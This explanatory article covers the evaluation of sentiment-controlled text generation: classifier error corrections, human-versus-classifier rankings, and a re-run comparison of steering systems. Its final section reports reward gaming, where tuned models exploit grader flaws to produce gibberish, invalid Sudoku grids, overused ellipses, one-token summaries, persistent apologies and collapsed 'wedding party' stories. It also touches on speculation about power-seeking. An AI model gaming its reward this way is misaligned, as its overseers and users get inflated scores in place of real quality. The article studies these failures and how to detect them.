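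Suppose a classifier correctly labels 93% of positive texts and 93% of negative texts, close to SiEBERT's average accuracy, and tuning raises the true share of positive continuations from 50% to 95%. Before tuning, the classifier mislabels as many positive texts as negative ones, so the measured share is also 50%. After tuning, it correctly labels 93% of the positive texts, or 88.35% of the total, and mislabels 7% of the negative texts, which adds 0.35%. The measured share is 88.7%, so the measured gain is 38.7 points, while the true gain is 45.

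As long as the error rates stay the same, the classifier shrinks every difference by the same factor, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.86 here. Apart from sampling error, the ranking of methods doesn't change. We can also recover the true share by rearranging the formula:

true share = (measured share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the tuned model, the corrected figure is (0.887 − 0.07) / 0.86, or 95%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

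The correction needs the right error rates for the text being classified, and tuning can change those rates. A model that learns to write effusive praise makes positive texts easier to recognise. It may also include praise in reviews that a reader would still call negative, and the classifier would then get more of those wrong. A model that learns understatement has the opposite effect, because its praise is easy to miss. The table shows invented examples of both, and its last column applies the correction with the original rates of 93%.

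| | True positive share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured share | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 93% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| Tuning that leaves the rates unchanged | 95% | 93% | 93% | 89% | 95% |
| Tuning towards effusive praise | 80% | 99% | 60% | 87% | 93% |
| Tuning towards understated praise | 95% | 80% | 93% | 76% | 81% |

The correction makes the error worse for the effusive model, giving an estimate of 93% when the true rate is 80%. The classifier also ranks the effusive model above the understated one, although the understated model writes positive text more often.

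A very high measured share of positive text can show that the classifier's rates differ from those on its benchmark. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 93%, a model that wrote only positive text would have a measured share of 93%. If the measured share is 98%, the formula gives a true share of 106%, which is impossible. The classifier must be more sensitive to this model's praise than to the praise in its benchmark, and the benchmark doesn't show its specificity on this model's text.

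A lower score doesn't prove that tuning has failed, either. If the classifier had BERT's overall contrast-set accuracy of 84.2% on both positive and negative continuations, it would label about 81% of continuations positive when 95% actually were.

Having people check a sample of each model's own output is safer. Suppose the classifier grades 1,000 continuations from the effusive model and labels 872 positive and 128 negative. Readers then check 100 from each group and judge that 91 of those labeled positive and 6 of those labeled negative are positive. The estimated share of positive continuations is 0.872 × 0.91 + 0.128 × 0.06, or 80%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This method needs no error rates from a benchmark, but researchers have to repeat it for every model they compare, and one experiment can involve dozens.

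Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, developed a correction for automatic graders that compare two systems and judge each comparison a win, a draw or a loss. They put the grader's error rates in a three-by-three table, which gives the probability of each automatic verdict given the verdict a person would reach. They estimate these rates from a limited number of human judgements, so the method also accounts for uncertainty in the rates.

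Deriu and colleagues tested a correction for automatic graders on chatbots, summaries and translations. Without the correction, the graders' results matched people's conclusions in only about half of the comparisons between systems. In about 30%, the graders' scores differed significantly where people found no significant difference, and in 10% to 20% they scored the wrong system higher. With the correction, the conclusions matched those of a full human evaluation in 95% of cases and required about half as many human judgements.

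The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the verdict a person would give, not on how hard the text is to grade. Preference tuning can easily violate this assumption, since it may make one model's text much easier to grade than another's.

### What happens when people read the same text?

Li and colleagues compared a classifier's scores with people's ratings for seven systems that rewrite sentences in a different tone. The systems had to reverse the sentiment of Yelp and Amazon reviews and make factual image captions romantic or humorous. For each kind of text, the researchers used a classifier to measure how often each system produced the requested tone. People rated how well 400 outputs from each system matched the request, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the classifier and the raters put the systems in the same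 order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Text | Rank correlation between classifier and people |
|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.991 |
| Image captions | 0.982 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.036 |

The classifier's scores for Amazon were misleading. It gave one of the older systems the highest score, 74.1%, but people rated that system only 2.9 out of 5. The system people rated highest, at 3.4, scored 48.0%. Li and colleagues read through the text and found that some types of product had mostly favourable reviews in the training data and others mostly unfavourable ones. The classifier was often unreliable when a rewriting system produced text that went against this pattern, such as a complaint about a product that customers usually like.

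The seven systems were also harder to tell apart on Amazon, where their average ratings ranged from 2.8 to 3.4, versus 2.1 to 4.2 on Yelp. When ratings are this close, small errors can change the order. But chance doesn't explain why the classifier scored the older system 26 percentage points higher. Li and colleagues concluded that automatic scores are useful while developing a system but can't replace human evaluation.

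A classifier can rank systems well but still judge individual texts poorly. *CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested this with four systems for controlling sentiment. Each system wrote three positive and three negative texts for each of 15 prefixes, such as "The book" and "The painting", for 360 texts in total. The researchers cut off unfinished final sentences, and five people rated how well each text matched the requested sentiment, as well as its coherence and its consistency with the prefix. The raters' agreement was 0.626 out of 1, much better than in Ramamurthy and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that Ke and colleagues discarded work from anyone who rated a deliberately damaged text above the others.

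The CTRLEval paper compared human sentiment ratings of model-written text with the scores of a BERT classifier that was 94.15% accurate on IMDb. It also introduced CTRLEval, a measure that needs no sentiment labels. CTRLEval gives a language model the text with a blank to fill, as in "It was ___", and compares the probabilities of words such as "good" and "bad". Because the wording of the prompt affects these probabilities, CTRLEval combines the results from 72 versions. CTRLEval's correlation with the human sentiment ratings was only 0.29, and the classifier's was lower.

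The classifier's scores were too close to be very useful. One text, about two girls who fall in love, ends with a reader who liked the book because it was realistic and funny. The classifier gave it a 99.82% probability of "positive". It gave 99.78% to another text, which praises the writing of an adventure story and calls it a must-read. People preferred the second text, rating it 4.6 compared with 3.8. If the classifier had labelled this pair without adding noise, it would have marked the first text, which people liked less, as preferred.

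This noise mostly cancels out when a classifier ranks systems over many texts, as the labellers' random errors did in 2019. But errors that favour one system, like those on Amazon, remain.

Using a newer language model as the judge may not solve the problem. On the sentences from Hemingway, a large model's ratings were only slightly closer to people's ratings than those of the small models trained to imitate it, although these sentences are probably harder to rate than movie reviews.

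In one experiment, a large difference in automatic scores nearly disappeared when people judged the text. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *SENSESHIFT*, trained a model to replace one sentence in a story or review with one that has a requested sentiment between −1 and 1. They used VADER, a program that combines a few rules with a list of words rated by people, both to label the training sentences and to grade the results. The most similar competitor was a version of Google's Gemma 2 that was about five times as large as their model and had learned from the same labels.

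| | SENSESHIFT | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentiment category according to VADER, stories | 78% | 75% |
| Correct sentiment category according to VADER, reviews | 85% | 73% |
| Better match to the requested sentiment according to people | 31.0% | 28.3% |

Both models in the table were trained on stories. Eight people compared the models' sentences in 55 stories and 45 reviews, without knowing which model had written which. They found both sentences equally good in 28.3% of cases and neither satisfactory in 12.4%. The percentages all fit a total of 113 judgements, so SENSESHIFT probably led by 35 judgements to 32. A lead that small could easily be due to chance. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that SENSESHIFT matches the requested sentiment better, but their human evaluation is too small to establish this.

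Unlike the human graders in this study, VADER was not independent, because SENSESHIFT was trained on its labels. Masoudian and colleagues describe using VADER for every model as "consistent and unbiased", except for models that only received instructions, which had no chance to learn how VADER labels sentiment. On stories, the best of these, a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, produced the correct sentiment category 66% of the time according to VADER. SENSESHIFT scored 12 points higher, but some of that gap may reflect its training on VADER's labels rather than better control of sentiment.

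Another classifier would have produced different labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Yelp reviews in the training data scored an average of 0.15 with VADER and −0.02 with a RoBERTa classifier. The RoBERTa scores were also about three times as spread out. Masoudian and colleagues knew that RoBERTa was more accurate but chose VADER because it is much faster. They acknowledge that VADER can miss implied sentiment.

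This weakness also affects a smaller experiment in the same paper. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to write positive, neutral or negative story endings, with and without the word "very". VADER scored the endings as more positive than requested, rarely gave extreme scores, and hardly changed its scores when "very" was added. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's poor control of sentiment. But an ending in which a child waits at the window for a dog that never comes home is very sad and contains hardly any negative words. VADER would probably score it as close to neutral, even if it was exactly what the researchers had asked for.

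## Do the rankings hold when the classifier or the prompts change?

Rafailov and colleagues ranked DPO above PPO using one classifier and one kind of prefix. Most developers of other sentiment-control systems have also used one of each, but they chose different ones, so their scores are hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz (2026) re-ran 12 systems under shared conditions in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. The order of the best systems changed with the classifier, while the weaker systems stayed in the same order. Two of the lowest scores probably come from runs with no steering.

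### Steering one token at a time

None of the specialised systems in the re-run uses DPO or PPO. Three of the best known, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, change the main language model's token probabilities during generation and leave its weights unchanged.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers GPT-2 using a tiny sentiment classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Before GPT-2 chooses each token, the classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the requested sentiment, and PPLM makes 3 to 10 small changes to the stored activations to raise that estimate. These changes can push the text towards nonsense, so PPLM also penalises KL divergence from the original model and blends the new token probabilities with the old ones. In the re-run, PPLM took 37 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for DExperts.

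Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a second, smaller language model instead of a classifier. They trained it on IMDb reviews with a code in front of each one for "positive" or "negative". For every possible next token, this model computes one probability under each code, and Bayes' rule turns the two into an estimate of the text's sentiment. If the text so far is evenly balanced and a token is twice as likely under the positive code, the estimate is two thirds, leaving aside an adjustment for length. GeDi then uses this formula:

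new probability ∝ main model's probability × (estimated probability of the requested sentiment)^ω

The re-run set ω to 30. If the main model gives two tokens equal probability, and one would bring the estimate to 66% and the other to 60%, the first becomes 17 times as probable as the second. Comparing the two codes also cancels out what they have in common. A model trained on movie reviews assigns high probability to words such as "cinematic" under either code, so the comparison raises their probability little. When Krause and colleagues generated text with the smaller model alone, it tended to turn any opening into a movie review.

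Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, added two models, an "expert" fine-tuned on about 4,000 positive movie reviews and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on about 4,000 negative ones:

new probability ∝ main model's probability × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α

α is 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. If a token has a 2% probability under the main model and the expert gives it twice the probability that the anti-expert does, its new weight is 2% × 2^3.2, or 18%, before rescaling. If α is zero, the last factor is 1, so the expert and anti-expert have no effect.

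### Prefixes that don't come from reviews

Dathathri and colleagues used short, general prefixes such as "The potato". In their examples, the potato is "a pretty bad idea" in the negative continuation, and the positive one introduces a favourite recipe. The re-run's version of this PPLM set has 35 prefixes.

Steering text from these prefixes is a different task from the movie-review test, where tuning only has to change which opinion the model gives. After "The potato", an ordinary GPT-2 may not give an opinion, so the steering has to introduce one. A system that learned about praise from movie reviews also has to apply it to unrelated subjects.

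Liu and colleagues took their prefixes from web pages. GPT-2-large wrote 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier scored them. From the results, the researchers chose 5,000 neutral prefixes, with 12 or 13 positive continuations, and 2,500 negative ones, with none. They also chose 2,500 positive prefixes, with at least 24 positive continuations. The negative and positive sets are "adversarial", meaning that the system has to write against the prefix. This table shows the share of positive continuations when the researchers asked for positive text:

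| System | After neutral prefixes | After negative prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 94.5% | 36.4% |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% |
| The positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 trained further on positive web text | 77.2% | 14.2% |
| CTRL (a model that follows tags such as star ratings) | 61.8% | 18.9% |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% |
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The ranking changes with the prefixes, even with the same classifier. The expert on its own moves from third place to first, and CTRL overtakes the model trained on web text. The expert's win would matter little to a reader, because Liu and colleagues found that the expert turned almost everything towards movies. Its text was also less predictable, with a perplexity of 64 compared with 46 for DExperts.

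Unsteered GPT-2 scored exactly 0.0% on 62,500 continuations, presumably the same ones that the researchers used to select the prefixes. A fresh batch would probably include a few positive continuations, so part of PPLM's 8.7% may not be due to steering.

### Twelve systems under shared conditions

Lorandi and Belz chose their systems from a 2023 literature search that returned 380 papers. Of these, 44 presented a method for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, and only 10 of the 44 had released both code and trained models. They kept eight of these systems and added CTRL, PPLM and two chat models, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B.

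Nine of the 12 systems took part in the test of sentiment alone. Apart from PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and the chat models, these were:

- Prior CTG, which learned from IMDb reviews how to represent each sentiment as a set of numbers that guides GPT-2
- DisCup, which puts a learned sequence of artificial tokens before the prefix
- BOLT, which adds adjustable biases to the model's logits
- CAT-PAW, which varies the strength of steering as the text proceeds

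There were four sets of prefixes. The overall scores weight each set by its size, so they mostly describe performance on neutral web text.

| Prefixes | Number | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM set | 35 | 0.5% |
| Neutral web-text prefixes from the DExperts experiment | 5,000 | 69% |
| Openings of short stories | 1,571 | 22% |
| Captions | 625 | 9% |

The re-run left out the adversarial prefixes, which had changed the ranking in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so it can't show which system is best at continuing a prefix with text of the opposite sentiment.

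For each prefix, every system wrote one positive and one negative text with each of three random seeds, or 43,386 texts in total. Three classifiers then measured control effectiveness. Lorandi and Belz first tested the classifiers on Yelp reviews:

| Classifier | Trained on | Accuracy on Yelp | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 90.5% | 88.5% | 92.5% |
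| T5 | SST-2 | 95.2% | 97.0% | 93.4% |
| DeBERTa | Yelp | 85.7% | 72.9% | 98.5% |

(The last column follows from the paper's other figures if half of the reviews are positive.) DeBERTa did worst, although it was the only one of the three trained on Yelp reviews. It missed 27% of the positive reviews but very few of the negative ones.

### Does the best system depend on the classifier?

These are the scores for control effectiveness, in percent. "With examples" means that the chat model saw two sample requests and answers first.

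| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 |
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 with examples | 82.4 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 82.1 |
| Falcon | 79.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| PPLM | 74.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Falcon with examples | 66.3 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
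| BOLT | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| CAT-PAW | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

The last five rows are in the same order with all three classifiers, but the order at the top changes. GeDi beats Prior CTG by 2 points with DistilBERT and by 5 with T5, but loses by 11 with DeBERTa. Random sampling can't explain differences of that size with this many texts.

DeBERTa's tendency to miss praise partly explains this. GeDi's score was nearly perfect for negative requests and lower for positive ones. If DeBERTa labelled all of GeDi's negative texts correctly, it must have labelled only about 62% of the positive ones as positive.

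But the same tendency did not hurt Prior CTG. If DeBERTa made errors at the same rates as on Yelp, even a perfect system would score only 85.7%, but Prior CTG scored 92.3%. DeBERTa evidently recognises Prior CTG's praise more reliably than GeDi's. Prior CTG's developers had used DeBERTa to evaluate their system, so they may have settled on a design that suits this classifier. GeDi's positive text may also be weaker than the other two classifiers' scores suggest. Someone would have to read the texts to find out.

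Using several classifiers helps, but the result depends on how their outputs are combined. By majority vote, GeDi comes first with 97.4% and Prior CTG third with 92.4%. When the three scores are averaged, Prior CTG comes first and GeDi third. Lorandi and Belz preferred the average because DistilBERT and T5 tend to agree and would usually outvote DeBERTa. However, DistilBERT and T5 were both trained on SST-2, so two thirds of the average still comes from classifiers with the same training data. Counting those two as one would lower GeDi's score to about 89% and put it behind Llama 2.

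Rankings by fluency also depend on the measure. Lorandi and Belz compared perplexity with SLOR, a score that adjusts for rare words. The two measures rank the systems almost identically when the chat models are excluded, but the scores are practically uncorrelated when they are included. Falcon prompted without examples has a perplexity of 1,911, among the worst in the test, but a higher SLOR than most of the specialised systems.

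### New scores and old ones

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their sentiment scores with the developers' own scores on the same prefixes:

| System | Prefixes | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | PPLM set | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| BOLT | PPLM set | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM | PPLM set | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | PPLM set | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| DisCup | neutral web text | 94.3% | 92.2% |
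| DExperts | neutral web text | 95.4% | 50.5% |

The re-run scores on the PPLM set come from only 210 texts per system, so they have a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points. PPLM's gain could therefore be due to chance, but the changes for Prior CTG, BOLT and CAT-PAW are probably too large to be explained that way.

Across eight pairs of old and new scores, including two for topic control, the correlation is 0.31, which is not statistically significant. With so few pairs, it would have to be about 0.71 to reach significance. Removing one system, DExperts, raises the correlation to 0.74, just short of significance for seven pairs. The figure of 0.31 may therefore understate how good a guide the original scores are.

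An earlier study supports this for some of the systems. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, re-ran Prior CTG and a related system, Multi CTG, using the developers' code, prefixes and classifiers. Prior CTG scored 99.3%, down from 99.7% in the original. The original order held in all 31 comparisons between versions of the systems, on sentiment and other measures.

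Prior CTG's score of only 91.6% on the same prefixes in 2026 is therefore surprising. The change from one classifier to three may not explain it, because DeBERTa, the only classifier used for sentiment in 2024, gave Prior CTG almost the same overall score as the other two did in 2026. If the three also agree on these 35 prefixes, Prior CTG's text must have changed, perhaps because of different settings.

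PPLM's scores also vary with its setup. Liu and colleagues retrained its classifier to work with a larger GPT-2. On neutral web-text prefixes, PPLM then scored 52.7% for positive requests and 61.0% for negative ones, an average of 57%. The re-run used the classifier that PPLM's developers released and scored 74% overall.

### Why did DExperts score 50%?

Suppose a system ignores the requested sentiment and 70% of its texts are labelled positive. It will score 70% on requests for positive text and 30% on requests for negative text, for an average of 50%. The average would be 50% whatever share of its texts were labelled positive. A biased classifier or an unusual set of prefixes can't change it, because anything that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount.

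DExperts scored between 50.3% and 50.5% with all three classifiers, which is what we would expect from GPT-2 without steering. A likely explanation is in the appendix to the 2026 study, which lists α as 0.0 for DExperts, although Liu and colleagues had used 3.2 and −3.2. At zero, the expert and anti-expert have no effect. Lorandi and Belz write that they used the settings from the original papers, and single out the DExperts result as a particularly large discrepancy without mentioning this setting.

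The listed value could be a misprint. Using 3.2 for both kinds of request would also produce a score of 50%. The texts that Lorandi and Belz released should distinguish these explanations, because about half of the texts generated from neutral prefixes should be positive if α was zero, and about 95% if it was always 3.2.

Either way, 50.5% isn't a fair measure of DExperts. It also conflicts with a 2021 study in which Liu and colleagues asked people to compare continuations of positive prefixes when the request was for negative text. DExperts won 62% to 78% of its comparisons with unsteered GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and the model trained further on web text.

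Multi CTG shows the same pattern in a test that asked for a sentiment and one of four topics together.

| | Expected by chance | Multi CTG in 2026 | Multi CTG in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentiment | 50% | 50.1% | 84.9% |
| Correct topic | 25% | 24.9% | 84.5% |
| Both correct | 12.5% | 12.5% | not measured |

The 2024 figures come from Lorandi and Belz's own earlier re-run. New prefixes and classifiers might lower those scores but are very unlikely to bring both down to chance. The 2026 run probably failed to pass the requests on to the system.

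Lorandi and Belz conclude that published results may substantially misrepresent what these systems can do. The lower scores for BOLT and Prior CTG partly support this, but the most dramatic example, DExperts, does not. Checking whether positive and negative requests produced different texts would have revealed both problems before the systems were ranked.

### What the shared conditions did not equalise

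DExperts and DisCup wrote texts of up to 20 tokens, Prior CTG and BOLT up to 50, and GeDi and the chat models up to 100. Classifiers make more mistakes on short texts, so the shorter limit could have put DisCup at a disadvantage.

Some systems also share training data with the classifiers that grade them. The DExperts models were trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. BOLT's guiding classifier and the DeBERTa grader were both trained on Yelp reviews, although BOLT scored slightly lower with DeBERTa than with DistilBERT. Sharing data is less serious than using the same classifier for training and grading, and the study doesn't list any of its three graders as part of a system it tested.

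The comparison with chat models doesn't fully support Lorandi and Belz's conclusion that specialised systems consistently do better. On sentiment, Llama 2 prompted without examples was within 2 points of the best system and far ahead of PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW. Llama 2 and Falcon are also from 2023, so the result can't be applied to the much stronger models available by late 2026.

Adding examples made both chat models perform worse, and Lorandi and Belz infer that examples don't help with this task. But the problem may be these particular examples. For the PPLM and web-text prefixes, the "positive" example was a factual sentence about the cooling of the Moon's interior, and the "negative" one stated the size of a test article for a company's sail. Neither expresses the requested sentiment, so they may have taught the models to ignore the request.

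Lorandi and Belz acknowledge that they had no human evaluation, but people have compared a few of these systems in other experiments. Krause and colleagues asked people to judge continuations of 50 book openings and found that GeDi controlled the tone slightly better than PPLM. The re-run put the two systems in the same order, but with a much larger gap of 17 points. The order of GeDi and Prior CTG depends on the classifier, and the re-run includes no human judgements that could show which is better.

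## What happens when a model is trained hard against its grader?

A classifier that misjudges only one ordinary review in 10,000 can still be a poor grader for a model trained to score highly on it. Training makes all high-scoring text more common, including text that the classifier scores highly by mistake. Over-optimisation begins when most of the gains in score come from such mistakes.

### How a rare error becomes a common output

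Suppose half of the reference model's continuations are complaints, which the classifier gives log odds of −3, and nearly half are ordinary praise, which it gives +3. One in 10,000 is a meaningless phrase that the classifier wrongly scores at +8, about the level that OpenAI's 2019 model reached with gibberish. The table applies the factor e^(reward / β) from the formula for the best tuned model.

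| β | Complaints | Ordinary praise | Meaningless phrase | Average log odds | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 49.99% | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 77% | 0.04% | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 0.2% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 97% | 3% | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 18% | 82% | 7.1 | 7.2 |

Tuning does what the researchers want until β reaches 1. When β then falls to 0.5, the average score more than doubles, but most of the praise disappears. Judged by average score alone, this last step would look the most successful.

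The phrase becomes more common than ordinary praise when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it originally was. Here its reward is 5 higher and it was about 5,000 times rarer. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5, so the phrase overtakes ordinary praise once β falls below about 0.59.

Real training only approaches this optimum, and PPO can't reinforce a phrase until the model has written it. But the untuned model would write this phrase about 200 times in a run of two million continuations, like those in the 2019 mock task. DPO's movie-review test used fixed data from 100,000 continuations. About ten of those would contain the phrase, and each would normally be preferred in all three of its pairs.

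### Where the errors come from

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three causes of such errors: noise in the labels, correlations that occur naturally in the training data, and text unlike anything the reward model has learned from. The paper demonstrates each one with Sudoku puzzles written out as text, since a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The model received the first 36 to 80 of a grid's 81 numbers and wrote the rest, and the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the grid was valid.

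| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's training data | Accuracy on held-out grids | Reward during tuning | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in labels | 500 of a million grids wrongly labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Natural correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids repeated a number among the last nine | 99.9% | 0.98 for invalid grids without such a repeat | about 7% |
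| Shift in inputs | every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the first experiment, no correctly labelled grid ended in 7, so the classifier learned to treat a final 7 as proof that a grid was valid. It accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers showed it. After tuning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. A model trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, had produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Imitation copies an error about as often as it occurs in the data, whereas reinforcement learning can make the error the usual output.

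The third classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. Its accuracy on held-out grids didn't reveal this, because those grids all ended in 1 too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues that where a reward model disagrees with the standard matters as well as how often, and that agreement on a fixed test set doesn't capture how the disagreements affect a model whose output keeps changing.

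The same failures appeared in ordinary language. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translation model on a reward learned from experts' marks for errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, and during tuning the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. Translation quality, measured by overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before tuning. In another run, the model favoured "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the training data, and wrote that countries had been able to "conduct the evidence" of a virus. The researchers suspected that if they banned one such word, the model would start overusing another.

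They also tuned a summariser against a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its sources. No summary in the classifier's training data had fewer than seven tokens. Over 90% of the tuned model's summaries had one or two tokens, which leaves little room for a false statement.

None of these experiments used a sentiment reward, and in the Sudoku runs the researchers chose the β that gave the highest reward, which makes gaming more likely. The experiments were designed to show that the problem exists, and their results don't show how common it is. But sentiment classifiers have the same three weaknesses. Some reviews have labels that don't match their text, the word "horror" correlates with unfavourable ratings, and the training data contains no gibberish. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a newer example of an unintended correlation, in which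 a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The tuned model apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer called Janus, gives a vivid but poorly documented account of an over-optimised sentiment reward. Janus heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, that researchers there had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a positive-sentiment reward. Whatever prefix they gave it, the continuation ended up describing a wedding party. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

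Janus introduces the account with "something like this" and gives no samples, counts or training settings. Christiano told Janus that the researchers had tried only prefixes from a fiction dataset and that he knew of no further investigation. Christiano also co-authored the 2019 experiments on fiction, so the model may have come from that project, but nothing in the post confirms this.

A commenter on the post suggested that the sentiment model was weak and probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, which would make a wedding the highest-scoring continuation of any story. Under the formula for the best tuned model, even a small difference in confidence can have a large effect. For example, if the classifier gives a wedding a 99.9% probability of "positive" and a picnic 99%, their log odds differ by 2.3. If the reward is the log odds and β is 0.25, tuning multiplies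 the wedding's probability relative to the picnic's by about 10,000. A reader would call both scenes happy, so a model can lose nearly all its variety even when the classifier labels every text correctly.

Janus thought the section break might be an early form of power-seeking, since it frees the model from the constraints of the story so far. A simpler explanation may be that books often start a new scene after a section break, so when a story has no natural way to reach a wedding, a break is the least improbable way to get a high score.

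Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*. Most of Janus's other examples came from an OpenAI model that Janus believed was trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but a correction at the top of the post withdraws that claim. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, a 2023 reply, tested a later model that was trained with RLHF. It did not share the earlier model's strong preference for 97 when asked for a random number, and on some prompts its answers varied more than the base model's. RLHF therefore doesn't always cause mode collapse, but this result is weak evidence about the wedding parties, which came from a model that had by all accounts been trained much too hard against its grader.

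### What can a single average hide?

A model can get a high average score while producing at least three kinds of bad text, each of which needs a different check: nonsense, fluent text that repeats itself, and fluent text that the classifier scores highly but a reader dislikes.

| | Nonsense | Fluent but repetitive text | Fluent text that only the classifier likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | usually catches it | can improve as text gets worse | misses it |
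| Distinct n-grams | misses varied nonsense | catches repeated wording | misses it |
| Independent grader | may catch it | usually misses it | catches errors it doesn't share |
| Human readers | catch it | miss repetition across texts they see singly | catch it if asked about sentiment |

Perplexity is high for most nonsense but low for repetitive text, which is easy to predict. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), researchers trained models to write about a chosen topic. As the output of the directly fine-tuned models collapsed into a few repeated tokens, its perplexity fell, which would normally count as an improvement.

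An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and the distinct n-gram rate is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The rate must be computed over many continuations together to detect repetition between them. If a model writes the same 20-word sentence 100 times and no word pair occurs twice within the sentence, the rate for pairs is 100% when computed for each text separately but 1% when computed for all of them together. A high rate doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense. In the 2019 mock task, the text was varied but nonsensical.

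The wedding-party stories would probably pass both checks, since each could reach its wedding in different words. One commenter on the 2023 reply pointed out that token-level entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next word, can be high even when every story ends up at a wedding. The commenter proposed comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The post's author had already tried this and given up because similar answers had embeddings that were far apart.

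An independent grader helps when its mistakes differ from those of the classifier used in training. *SAGA* (2026), which tunes models to write grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, routinely tests for gaming with two parsers. One supplies the reward, and the other, trained on different data, checks the output. The researchers treat it as a sign of gaming if the first parser's score exceeds the second's by more than 0.20. They also look for a 4-gram repetition rate above 0.15 and a marked drop in vocabulary variety. Pairs of sentiment classifiers are easy to find, but many classifiers were trained on the same movie reviews, so the second may make the same mistakes as the first.

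People can recognise nonsense and false cheer, but in most evaluations they read one continuation, or one pair, at a time. A rater who sees a single continuation about a wedding has no reason to object. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this as a limit of any measure that scores outputs separately, because a collapsed model's outputs are good by that measure. The simplest remedy is to show a rater 20 continuations of different prefixes on one page.

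### What does a KL limit prevent?

A KL limit restricts how much more common a flawed text can become, most tightly for text the reference model would almost never write. This table shows the largest share of a tuned model's output that a flawed text could take up under each of three limits, if the text's reward were high enough.

| Frequency under the reference model | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 3 nats | Limit of 10 nats |
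|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 53% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 40% | 100% |
| 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 2% | 6% | 21% |

A KL limit protects the language of a text much better than its subject. The last row is roughly what we might expect for a particular string of gibberish. A limit of 3 nats still allows that string in one output out of 16, because the divergence is an average and a few extreme continuations can account for all of it. The first row could describe wedding parties. If one story in 1,000 contained one, a model could put one in every story at a divergence of 6.9 nats, well below the target of 10 that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment.

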